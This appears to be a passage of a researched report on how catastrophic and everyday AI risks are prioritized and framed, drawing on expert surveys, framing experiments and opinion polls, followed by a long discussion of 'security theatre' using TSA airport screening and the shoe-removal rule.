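Many respondents took extreme risks seriously. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with 10 million or more deaths by 2050, and that 33% expected AI to escape human control permanently within ten years. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans…* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the more modest finding that dozens of respondents put the odds of losing control at 10% or higher, which is very different from expecting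 it to happen.

These figures may not represent the views of security officials in general. Of the respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the project. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) described catastrophic loss of control as one of the project's main subjects. Officials who think loss of control is science fiction may have been less inclined to complete a 70-question survey about AI.

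### What AI experts rate as catastrophic

The broadest comparison of AI risks is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. It used the Delphi method, which lets experts learn from one another without prominent participants dominating the discussion. In September 2025 the experts answered alone and could explain their reasons. In October and again in November, they saw how the others had answered, read the anonymous explanations and could change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

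For each risk, experts estimated the probability of each of five levels of harm over the next five years, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, environmental damage and loss of privacy. "Severe" harm meant up to a million deaths or a loss of $100 million to $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm, the top level, meant more than a million deaths, a loss of at least $100 billion, or damage such as the global collapse of democracy. Experts made one set of estimates assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and another assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

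Without new measures, the average expert estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. "Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, malfunction or an AI system pursuing goals of its own. With pragmatic measures, five risks remained above 10%:

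| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with pragmatic measures | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 84 |
| Environmental harm | 12% | 34 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 66 |
| Power centralization | 11% | 80 |

The last three risks can arise without an attacker. Data centres can use too much energy, employers can replace workers, and a few companies can take most of the gains from AI. An agency that looks for adversaries would have little reason to work on any of these. A government that equates catastrophic AI risk with security risk would therefore overlook part of what these experts fear most.

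Experts also put the chance of catastrophe from "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, at 16.6%. This fell to 7% with pragmatic measures, one of the largest drops for any risk. Officials who say the country must win the AI race see a rival's lead as the danger, but the experts also saw danger in the race itself.

Even with pragmatic measures, experts saw more than a 5% chance of catastrophe from each of the 24 risks, including everyday harms such as fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy. Small harms, such as those from biased hiring software, can add up to a catastrophe. One expert argued that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which over five years comes to $100 billion and meets the threshold for a catastrophe.

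That threshold is also the main reason to be careful with these results. The scale treats a loss of $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths. At the $7 million per life suggested in the Homeland Security study, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $7 trillion, 70 times as much. An expert rating unemployment may have pictured a costly recession, while one rating weapons pictured a pandemic, and both would have called the outcome catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. They had raised the threshold from $10 billion after a trial run because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

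It would also be a mistake to combine the percentages into an overall chance of catastrophe, because the risks are not independent and some overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a pathogen, for example, could count under both of the top two. Treating 18 risks as independent, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give a chance of at least one of 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way.

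The panel may lean towards alarm as well. Of the 826 experts invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and others volunteered. Experts rated the severity only of risks in their own field, and people tend to specialise in problems they think are serious. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm. Earlier research also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

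One question partly avoids this problem, because all the experts could choose from all 24 risks when naming up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralization second, with 23.5%. Power centralization is therefore the best-supported of the non-security risks, since it ranked near the top whether or not the respondents were specialists.

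Overreliance, which covers people trusting AI too much in an emergency or becoming emotionally dependent on it, ranked 8th as a concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may worry about it for reasons other than severity, or that the severity scale misses some of what worries them. Overreliance might harm a great many people slightly, which a scale based on deaths and dollars would not measure well. Governments that set priorities only by the chance of catastrophe would rank such harms near the bottom, even though experts are worried about them.

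Neither ranking shows where additional spending would do the most good, because the researchers did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

### The opposite complaint from Australia

Some experts think governments neglect AI's security risks rather than its other risks. *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, September 2025) described an exercise in which 64 experts assessed five threats to Australia, using a method from Britain's national risk assessment. They estimated a 40–50% chance that AI would cause at least moderate harm within five years by giving more people access to dangerous capabilities. If that happened, they expected 201 to 1,000 deaths or $2 billion to $20 billion in damage a year. They gave loss of control a 10–20% chance. Depending on the threat, between 78% and 93% of the experts called the government's measures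 inadequate.

These probabilities look higher than those in the 272-expert study partly because "moderate" harm began at only ten deaths or just over $20 million in costs. The exercise also used the security label broadly, as one of its five threats was AI agents that make things up or do their work badly, which can happen without an adversary.

The article argues that existing regulators have most other AI risks under control. It says the medicines regulator can deal with AI in medical devices and the aviation authority with AI in aircraft, but nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI. The claim about general-purpose AI is persuasive, but the survey provides no evidence that existing regulators have the other risks under control, because the experts assessed only the five security threats.

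People may overlook risks that a list leaves out. In one study described by Slovic and colleagues, people used a diagram of possible causes to estimate why cars fail to start. When the researchers removed several major causes, including the ignition, the share of failures that people attributed to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but it only doubled. Experienced mechanics did little better. Experts shown a list of five security threats may likewise forget about a biased lending system, or assume that somebody else is dealing with it.

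The Australian complaint and the opposite one can both be right, because they concern different measures of priority. A government can talk constantly about AI-designed weapons without giving any agency the legal power to inspect an AI developer, while its medicines regulator can have the staff and legal power to deal with a faulty diagnostic tool that no minister mentions.

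## Experiments that change how a risk is described

Friedman's survey couldn't show whether an official can make people hold the government responsible for a risk just by calling it a threat to the nation. To find out, researchers have to write different descriptions of the risk and randomly assign people to read one of them.

### Why the description has to be random

If people who have read about AI as a national security threat want more money spent on it than people who haven't, the reading may have persuaded them. But people who already fear hostile states are more likely to read about them, which would produce the same gap.

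In an experiment, the researcher takes one group of people and, in effect, tosses a coin to decide who reads which description. If the group is large, the two halves will be much alike in age, politics and existing fears, and even in ways nobody thought to measure. The effect of the frame is then a subtraction:

effect of the frame = average answer with the security description − average answer without it

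If support for a new AI agency averages 6.1 out of 10 among people who read the security description and 5.6 among those who don't, the estimated effect is half a point, with some error from chance differences between the randomly assigned groups.

Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, surveyed the same people just before and just after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. Those who already saw cyberattacks as threatening felt more threatened afterwards, while those who had thought them harmless became more certain that they were. Opposite reactions like these can cancel out in an average. But exposure to the attack wasn't randomly assigned, and the survey had no comparison group for whom the attack hadn't happened, so other news that week could have contributed to these changes.

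Random assignment isolates the effect of a whole message, but it can't separate the effects of different ideas within it. If the security description quotes a general and the neutral one quotes nobody, the researcher can't tell whether readers responded to the threat or to the general.

### Warnings of extinction

Critics of AI companies often argue that talk of human extinction draws attention away from biased software, deepfakes and lost jobs. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) calls this the "distraction hypothesis" and reports three online experiments that tested it in 2024. The 10,800 participants, none of whom took part twice, were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

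Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity, another's were about its present harms, and the third's were about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same tone.

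Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this mixed two questions together, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third experiment included all three questions.

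The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
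| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would fall below 0.05 by chance even if every hypothesis were false, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

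Only one of the seven changes is negative. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed the threshold. That result would have encouraged the critics if it had been published alone, but Hoes and Gilardi found no such drop when they asked the question again in June with more people.

The experiment was large enough for its finding of no effect to be informative. The June figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way on the ten-point scales, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points in the perceived likelihood or impact of immediate harms is unlikely. In June, all four groups also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

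This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about discrimination or job losses. It is weaker evidence about priorities, because people rated each risk separately and could score them all highly, whereas a government can't give every risk high priority in its budget. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, but they base their conclusion on the separate ratings. Friedman's method, which forced people to choose between two risks, would have been a harder test. Five headlines in one sitting may also have less influence than years of news coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is careful to claim only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

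The extinction message may also be too weak to distract anybody. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* reports a test of AI messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The Centre and its co-authors want to build public demand for regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages fail. Even if extinction moves few people, a more gripping subject could still crowd out other concerns.

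National security could be such a subject, and it also differs from extinction in how the story is told. In a typical extinction story, AI escapes human control and endangers all of humanity, which is the referent object, and there is no enemy. A security story usually has both an enemy and a state that must respond, which gives readers a reason to want an intelligence agency involved. Hoes and Gilardi didn't test a security story, so their result doesn't show what effect one would have.

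Findings about the public also may not apply to governments. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* gives some reason to think that individual legislators resemble other people. It tested how much American legislators knew about the cost of policy proposals and how much they learned from expert research, and they did about as well as the public on both. But a government can neglect a risk without anyone in it changing their mind. If a ministry has ten AI specialists and the minister assigns eight of them to catastrophic risks, only two are left to work on fraud, even if all ten are worried about it.

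### Enemies and arms races

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2019 report on American attitudes to AI includes an early experiment on describing AI as a race with China, in the chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some respondents read one of three short news articles. The first urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior National Security Council official. The second warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

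Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this risked a faster arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average they mildly agreed with both. Many saw no conflict between the two policies, and the correlation between the answers was only −0.05.

The articles had little effect. The nationalist article did not increase agreement with military investment. Only the Musk article had an effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. That result may have been due to chance, because three articles and two questions make six tests. If the tests were independent and none of the articles had any effect, the probability of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. The Hawking article contained the same warning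 about war and did not reduce agreement.

The experiment is also a poor test of the security frame, because everyone, including the people who read no article, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe were therefore comparing people who had heard about the race once with people who had heard about it twice. Repeating the study now would raise a similar problem even without that introduction. Pew Research Center notes that President Trump has declared the United States to be "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", so many people in any comparison group will already know the argument.

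Rivalry appears to have more influence where the danger is closer. In *Public Opinion and National Security*, Singer (2024) used surveys and natural experiments, in which an event outside the researcher's control determines who is exposed to the factor being studied, in Britain, Taiwan and Israel. Singer concludes that people become more willing to bear economic costs when their country faces technological competition from an adversary. They also respond hawkishly to threats even when better defensive technology, such as Israel's missile shield, protects them from physical harm. The Israeli result fits the theory that a security frame can work without a high death toll. But Taiwan and Israel face real threats from their opponents, and a warning may have less effect in a country where the threat is distant.

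A different kind of experiment tests what makes people accept a security label. In *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023) showed 3,036 people in the United States, Britain and Israel about seven imaginary attacks each and asked whether they would call each attack cyberterrorism. The attacks varied at random in method, target, outcome, attacker and motive.

Respondents were reluctant to use the word when the attacker was unknown, an individual or a loose collective of hackers, however much damage the attack did. But they used it even more readily for attacks that stole and published sensitive data than for attacks that caused explosions. Answers were much the same in all three countries. So a loss of privacy, usually an everyday harm, can acquire a security label if it is caused by an organised enemy rather than a careless company.

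Shandler and colleagues argue that the terrorism label matters because it can trigger counterterrorism powers. They cite earlier research in which seeing an attack as terrorism instead of crime changed how afraid people were, which in turn changed how willing they were to give up civil liberties. Their own experiment examines only the labelling. It supports the Copenhagen School's idea that an audience can reject a securitizing move, but doesn't show what happens to a budget when the audience accepts one.

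A direct test of the security frame would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe a voice-cloning scam to half of their respondents as a threat to national security and to the other half as a consumer problem, keeping the losses and the proposed remedy the same. Everyone would then divide a fixed budget between the scam and other risks. Repeating the test with biased lending software would show whether the frame raises the priority only of harms that involve an adversary. Zhang and Dafoe ran a fairly similar test about the race with China, but they didn't ask anyone to divide a budget, and their study had no group without the security frame.

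### What state legislators clicked on

Lawmakers are harder to recruit than online volunteers, so Schiff and Schiff (2023) contacted them by email for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to invite more than 7,300 offices of American state legislators to a webinar on AI policy.

The email had six versions. Two told a story, two offered expert information with a fact sheet, and two only introduced the think tank. In each pair, one version used a technological competition frame and the other an ethics frame. The competition story was about growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). An office counted as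 engaged if somebody there clicked a link to the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Stories raised engagement by 34% compared with the plain introduction, and expert information raised it by 28%. These are relative increases, so if 3 offices in 100 had responded to the introduction, about 4 in 100 would have responded to a story. The competition frame did no better than the ethics frame among either Republicans or Democrats. Offices responded more in well-staffed legislatures and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

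Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, describes Washington very differently in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*: "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." The experiment is better evidence than a remark, but it concerns whether a legislator's aide will take a few seconds to open a link, while Sacks is talking about getting proposals through. State legislators also have no army or intelligence service to direct, and they received the emails a year before ChatGPT came out, so the word "China" may have more effect in a congressional committee in 2026.

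The experiment could also have missed a moderate advantage for one frame. If 4% of offices responded, each frame would have drawn about 150 responses from 3,650 offices, and a gap of 25 responses between frames could easily be due to chance. Still, the experiment counts against the idea that lawmakers pay attention to AI only when somebody mentions a foreign rival. A story about one man's wrongful arrest did just as well, and discrimination is one of the harms that a security frame tends to leave out.

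### Workplaces, police forces and armies

People might want different rules for uses of AI in which security concerns are more prominent. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) examined this in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* with a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between bundles of policy features. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025.

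Each respondent judged nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each about the workplace, policing and warfare, in random order. A proposal could aim to protect people's safety or promote innovation, come from governments or technology firms, and apply nationally or internationally. A computer assigned these features independently at random, so the researchers can work out how much each one adds to a proposal's chance of being picked.

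Proposals that aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than those that aimed at innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other two features. That understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so it couldn't affect the choice. When the aims differed, people must have picked the proposal that aimed at safety about 60% of the time.

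| Use of AI | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | Clear preference for safety | No clear preference | Slight preference for international |
| Policing | Clear preference for safety | Governments | Slight preference for international |
| Warfare | Clear preference for safety | Governments | Stronger preference for international |

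People wanted safety as much from AI used in the workplace as from AI used in war. The military setting made them want governments in charge, as securitization theory would suggest, but so did policing. The military setting also made them want more international rules, although concern for national security might have led them to protect their country's freedom of action. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people see military AI as a danger that crosses borders. Respondents in the two leading AI powers were exceptions. Across the three uses combined, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

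These differences do not show the effect of framing, because only the design of the regulation varied at random. Warfare and office work involve different machines and different victims, so respondents may have reacted to the uses themselves rather than to their descriptions. Each set of questions also began with a balanced account of benefits and risks, which is good practice for measuring preferences but the opposite of what a politician raising the alarm would do.

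Respondents with high incomes, degrees and managerial or professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did, and had a stronger preference for government authority over firms. Senior officials mostly belong to that group, so the result is relevant to the gap between the public and government.

### Eight questions about federal oversight

A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78% and was lowest for national security testing, according to the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The full questions, in its *AI Toplines* (2026), don't support the conclusion that security language puts voters off.

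| What the question offered | Chose oversight | Security language in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards or no regulation | 78% | Bioweapons |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | "Bad actors" and adversaries |
| More safety review or more focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | National security, cyberattacks, bioweapons |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | None |
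| Required or voluntary review | 65% | None |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | None |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | National security |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | National security, cyberattacks, bioweapons |

The apparent effect of security language on support changes direction depending on how that language is defined. The three questions that use the words "national security" averaged 63% support, against 69% for the other five. The five questions that mention weapons, attackers or national security in some form averaged 68%, against 66% for the other three.

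The policy also changed from question to question. The alternative to the most popular option was no regulation at all, which few voters like. The least popular option was an existing arrangement between the government and AI companies, and the question included a warning that it could give officials too much influence and slow American AI development. In the same poll, support for a local ban on new data centres depended heavily on the alternative. It was 57% when the alternative was to allow them with no rules for AI, and 38% when the alternative included safety rules. That 19-point difference is as large as the entire range across the eight questions about oversight.

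The AI Policy Institute can fairly say that more respondents favoured oversight every time, by at least five to two. Its interest in regulation is a reason to read the questions closely, but it published them in full. To measure the effect of the security frame, the institute would have had to split its sample randomly in half and describe the same policy to each half in different words, with the same objections.

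Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of national security testing (65% against 56%) and export controls (72% against 61%), while Democrats were more supportive of government-led standards (67% against 61%). A security frame might therefore change who supports AI regulation without changing total support much. That could matter a great deal in Congress, where a bill may need votes from both parties. The evidence is only suggestive, because the policies differed here too, and some Republicans may have supported testing because they trusted an administration they had voted for.

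The question that scored 69% set one security argument against another. Voters could support helping American companies stay ahead of foreign competitors or reviewing new models for dangers such as cyberattacks, and they preferred the review by more than three to one. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters also preferred stricter AI rules, even if China might take the lead.

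These answers suggest that voters can resist the security argument against regulation, at least in a survey, although *Mutually Assured Deregulation* claims it is nearly irresistible. The argument could still persuade the politicians and officials who write the rules. Change Research mentioned China to everyone it surveyed, so nobody knows how many more would have chosen strict rules if the question had left China out.

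## Testing whether security measures work: security theatre

Surveys can show that people want airport screening or safety tests for AI, but not whether either works. A measure can satisfy voters even if it doesn't make them safer. In *Beyond Fear* (2003), the security technologist Bruce Schneier gave the name "security theatre" to measures that create an illusion of greater security without reducing the risk.

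Schneier has defined security theatre both by its purpose and by its effect. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes it as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) describes it as measures that make people feel safer without making them any safer. Intent does not determine whether a measure works, since one meant for show may still stop an attacker and one designed in earnest may fail. The definition by effect is more useful because effects can sometimes be tested, while motives are hard to prove.

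### Five questions about shoes

*Beyond Fear* also contains a five-step test for any security measure. The rule that made American air passengers take off their shoes is a good one to test. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the country's airport checkpoints, introduced the rule in 2006.

The first step is to name the asset, which here is the aircraft and the people on board. Schneier warns that protecting an aircraft is a different problem from protecting a whole country, and an airport rule about shoes does nothing for people in a railway station.

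The second step is to describe the risk, including who might attack, how, and with what result. In December 2001 Richard Reid tried to set off explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami with 197 passengers. If they had gone off, they would probably have killed everyone on board.

Step three is to ask how well the measure reduces that risk. An X-ray machine can reveal a bomb in a shoe, but Reid boarded in Paris, so no officer at an American checkpoint would have seen him. A bomber who knows the rule can also hide explosives elsewhere. *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (Axios, 2025) reports that since 2013, travellers who paid for PreCheck, a programme for people who have passed a background check, had been able to keep their shoes on.

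The fourth step is to ask what new risks the measure creates. A long queue in front of a checkpoint is a target, and delays lead some people to drive, which is more dangerous than flying. Researchers at Cornell University estimated that new screening rules in late 2002 cut air travel by 6% and led to 129 extra road deaths in three months. Those rules were a much bigger change than requiring passengers to take off their shoes, but the mechanism is the same.

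Step five covers costs and trade-offs, such as money, convenience and privacy. Suppose taking off shoes takes 20 seconds for each of 800 million passengers a year, and their time is worth $30 an hour. The rule then costs about $133 million a year. If the bombing of an airliner costs $25 billion, as Stewart and Mueller assumed, the rule would pay for itself by preventing one bombing about every 190 years. If the rule also caused 20 extra road deaths a year, at $7 million each, its cost would roughly double, and it would have to prevent one bombing about every 90 years.

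That is still not much to ask. So although people complained about the inconvenience, the case against the rule depends on step three, and on whether a bomber who couldn't use shoes would give up or use something else.

### Why officials choose measures people can see

An official who drops a precaution shortly before an attack may well lose their job, even if the precaution would have made no difference, but nobody resigns for keeping a useless one that wastes a little of everybody's time. When TSA checkpoints at several airports did badly in undercover tests in 2015, the Homeland Security secretary immediately moved the agency's acting director to another post, according to a news report that Schneier reproduced in *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*.

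Schneier argues that frightened people press politicians to act, and that politicians respond with measures related to the last attack, such as screening shoes or confiscating liquids. He thinks the best defences are intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which "don't make good television". He gives the example of the group in London who planned to blow up airliners with liquid explosives. The police caught them through ordinary detective work, and would have done so whatever target they had chosen. But Reid got onto his flight with a bomb, so detective work needs some backup at the airport.

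The absence of attacks is weak evidence that a security measure works, though officials can also treat it as proof. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of an attack in any year by a third, from 3% to 2%. The chance of ten years without an attack then rises from 74% to 82%, so a decade without attacks is likely with or without the measure.

Measures that passengers never see may get less attention. Auditors found that the TSA had failed to enforce its own vetting rules at about 20 airports, and some workers kept active security badges for months despite notices that should have disqualified them (Newhouse, 2026, *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds*). It would be odd to search low-risk passengers while workers with suspect records can enter secure areas. The audit doesn't show that effort spent on passengers caused the lapses, though, and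 agencies also neglect plenty of visible work.

### What the undercover tests found

In 2015 ABC News reported the leaked results of tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, its internal watchdog. Staff posing as passengers got fake explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One of them set off an alarm, but the officer who patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

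Seventy attempts are enough to rule out bad luck, since a checkpoint that caught half of all weapons would practically never miss 67 out of 70. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* notes that the inspector general, John Roth, told Congress the testers had no specialised background or training, so their success did not depend on unusual skill. The TSA's own tests had shown much the same, so the results did not surprise the agency, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

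The leaked tests led to action. Roth (2015) testified that within 24 hours of the preliminary results, the secretary had ordered a plan to fix the problems. When the inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017, the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to an ABC News source quoted in Fortune (2017). That may be an improvement, but nobody outside the government knows whether the testers used the same methods.

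The TSA also runs its own undercover tests, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked into what happened to the results. Since 2015 TSA inspectors had submitted nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that by September 2018 the TSA had not formally resolved any of them through this process, and that it sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start work. The TSA later concluded that its test results weren't reliable enough for national analysis. In 2020 it started a new programme, Index Testing, to track how often selected airports detect certain items.

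A test can itself be security theatre if nobody acts on the result. The nine unresolved weaknesses may be a better guide than the 67 missed weapons to whether an agency takes a risk seriously. A poor score shows that the work is hard, but the agency also went three years without formally fixing the weaknesses, which suggests that it did not treat them as urgent.

### Detection and deterrence

Covert tests measure how often screeners find weapons brought to a checkpoint, but not how many people leave their weapons at home because they expect a search. Unlike a tester, a terrorist who is caught goes to prison and may expose everyone else in the plot.

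Even poor detection can therefore be a serious obstacle to a large group. If screeners catch each attacker with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* get through is (1 − *d*)^*n*. The table assumes that a single arrest stops the whole plot. Nineteen is the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001.

| Chance of catching each attacker | One attacker gets through | All of four get through | All of 19 get through |
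|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 38% |
| 20% | 80% | 41% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | Almost never |

Screening that misses 80% of weapons would be nearly useless against a lone bomber but quite good against a repeat of the September 11 attacks. The same failure rate can therefore support opposite conclusions about whether screening works, depending on which attack officials have in mind.

The best-known evidence for deterrence is from the early 1970s. The United States began searching all passengers and bags in January 1973, and hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973 (Rahmanan, 2026, *An ode to America's most useless federal agency*). The aviation professor Jeffrey Price cites this as a sign that even primitive screening deters attackers. Rahmanan adds that screening doesn't explain the whole fall. Another likely cause is a February 1973 agreement between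 the United States and Cuba to prosecute or return hijackers, many of whom had been heading for Havana. Still, the fall was so steep that the searches probably contributed to it.

Schneier told Rahmanan that the most important improvements since 2001 have been stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. Price replies that passengers may not realise a hijacking is under way, and that attackers might bring guns or explosives next time instead of knives. He is right that a locked door does not protect against a bomb. But the two men disagree less than they appear to, because Schneier also wants federal screeners at airports and objects to particular rules, such as those on liquids and small blades.

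Deterrence also complicates the definition of theatre, because attackers are put off by the detection rate they expect rather than the real one. A checkpoint that looks formidable but rarely finds anything could still reduce the number of attacks, and if it did, it wouldn't be theatre by the definition based on effect. The government would then have a reason to keep test results secret, because publishing a 95% failure rate would show attackers how weak the checkpoint is. Schneier distrusts this argument. In *Beyond Fear* he writes that secrecy hides abuse and deprives people of the information they need to judge whether a measure's benefits justify its drawbacks.

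### The end of the shoe rule

On July 8, 2025, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, announced that passengers could keep their shoes on at airport security. She said the government now had the technology and the "multi layers of screening" to allow it, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). Her department also said the change would make travel more pleasant and shorten queues.

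The inspector general was testing checkpoints again at about that time. In August he sent Noem an urgent warning that the new policy had "created a new security vulnerability" because certain body scanners reportedly couldn't scan shoes, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*. The department disputes that the change weakened security, International Business Times UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* reports.

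The handling of the warning supports Schneier's view of secrecy. The department classified a key finding as top secret and allowed only 13 people to see it, none of them in the TSA's leadership, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The TSA, which ran the checkpoints, could not properly discuss the problem with the auditors who had found it. Noem told Congress that her department had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. Secrecy can't explain the whole delay, because Duckworth says the TSA's acting head testified to having read the final report in November 2025 and agreed with it.

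In April 2026 Duckworth called for the old rule to return and accused Noem of a "willingness to gamble the American people's security". Blame like this makes officials reluctant to remove a precaution. The rule lasted almost 20 years, but Noem still removed it, probably because so many voters hated it. The pressure to keep visible measures therefore has limits.

If the inspector general is right, the shoe-removal rule, the most famous example of security theatre, provided some real security by making up for a blind spot in the scanners. That doesn't prove the rule was worth having, because a blind spot only matters if somebody tries to exploit it. The lack of shoe bombings since July 2025 is not good evidence for the new policy either, because supporters of the old rule could have pointed to the same lack in the years before. The newest checkpoint test results are secret, and public debate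 still relies on the leaked figures from 2015 and 2017.

### When reassurance is worth having

Schneier himself has defended some security theatre. In 2007 he visited friends in a maternity ward where each baby wore a bracelet that set off an alarm at the door. Kidnappers had taken about 233 babies in the United States over 22 years, or one in 375,000 born, whereas one in 145 died in infancy. He concluded that the bracelets were mainly there to calm the mothers, and that this was a good reason to have them, because the mothers were more afraid than the facts justified and a cheap bracelet brought their fear closer to the actual risk.

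He says the same about the soldiers who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after September 11. They were useless against terrorists but probably helped get people flying again. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a 2008 response, claims more broadly that many people would not have flown at all without checkpoints. Such reassurance can be well worth providing even if it never stops a terrorist, because it can save lives. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 Americans died on the roads in the year after the attacks because they drove to avoid flying.

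The argument for security theatre only works when public fear exceeds the danger, so it depends on knowing how large the danger is. Figures are available for baby kidnappings, but experts' estimates differ enormously for the danger that an AI system might help someone make a pathogen. Nobody can say whether the public is too frightened of this or not frightened enough, and reassurance makes matters worse if people are not frightened enough.

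Security theatre also has to be cheap, and Schneier thinks it usually isn't once lost time and freedom are counted along with the money. The public also has to stay convinced that the measures work. Schneier observes in *The Feeling and Reality of Security* that people's sense of security tends to move towards the truth once they notice how a measure performs. An agency that relies on reassurance therefore has a motive to hide bad test results, including from those who could fix the problem.

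Reassuring nervous passengers can be useful because it gets them on the plane. But a security measure may also reassure the minister, who may then stop looking for a solution. This failure is more likely in technology policy, where most voters know little about the details.

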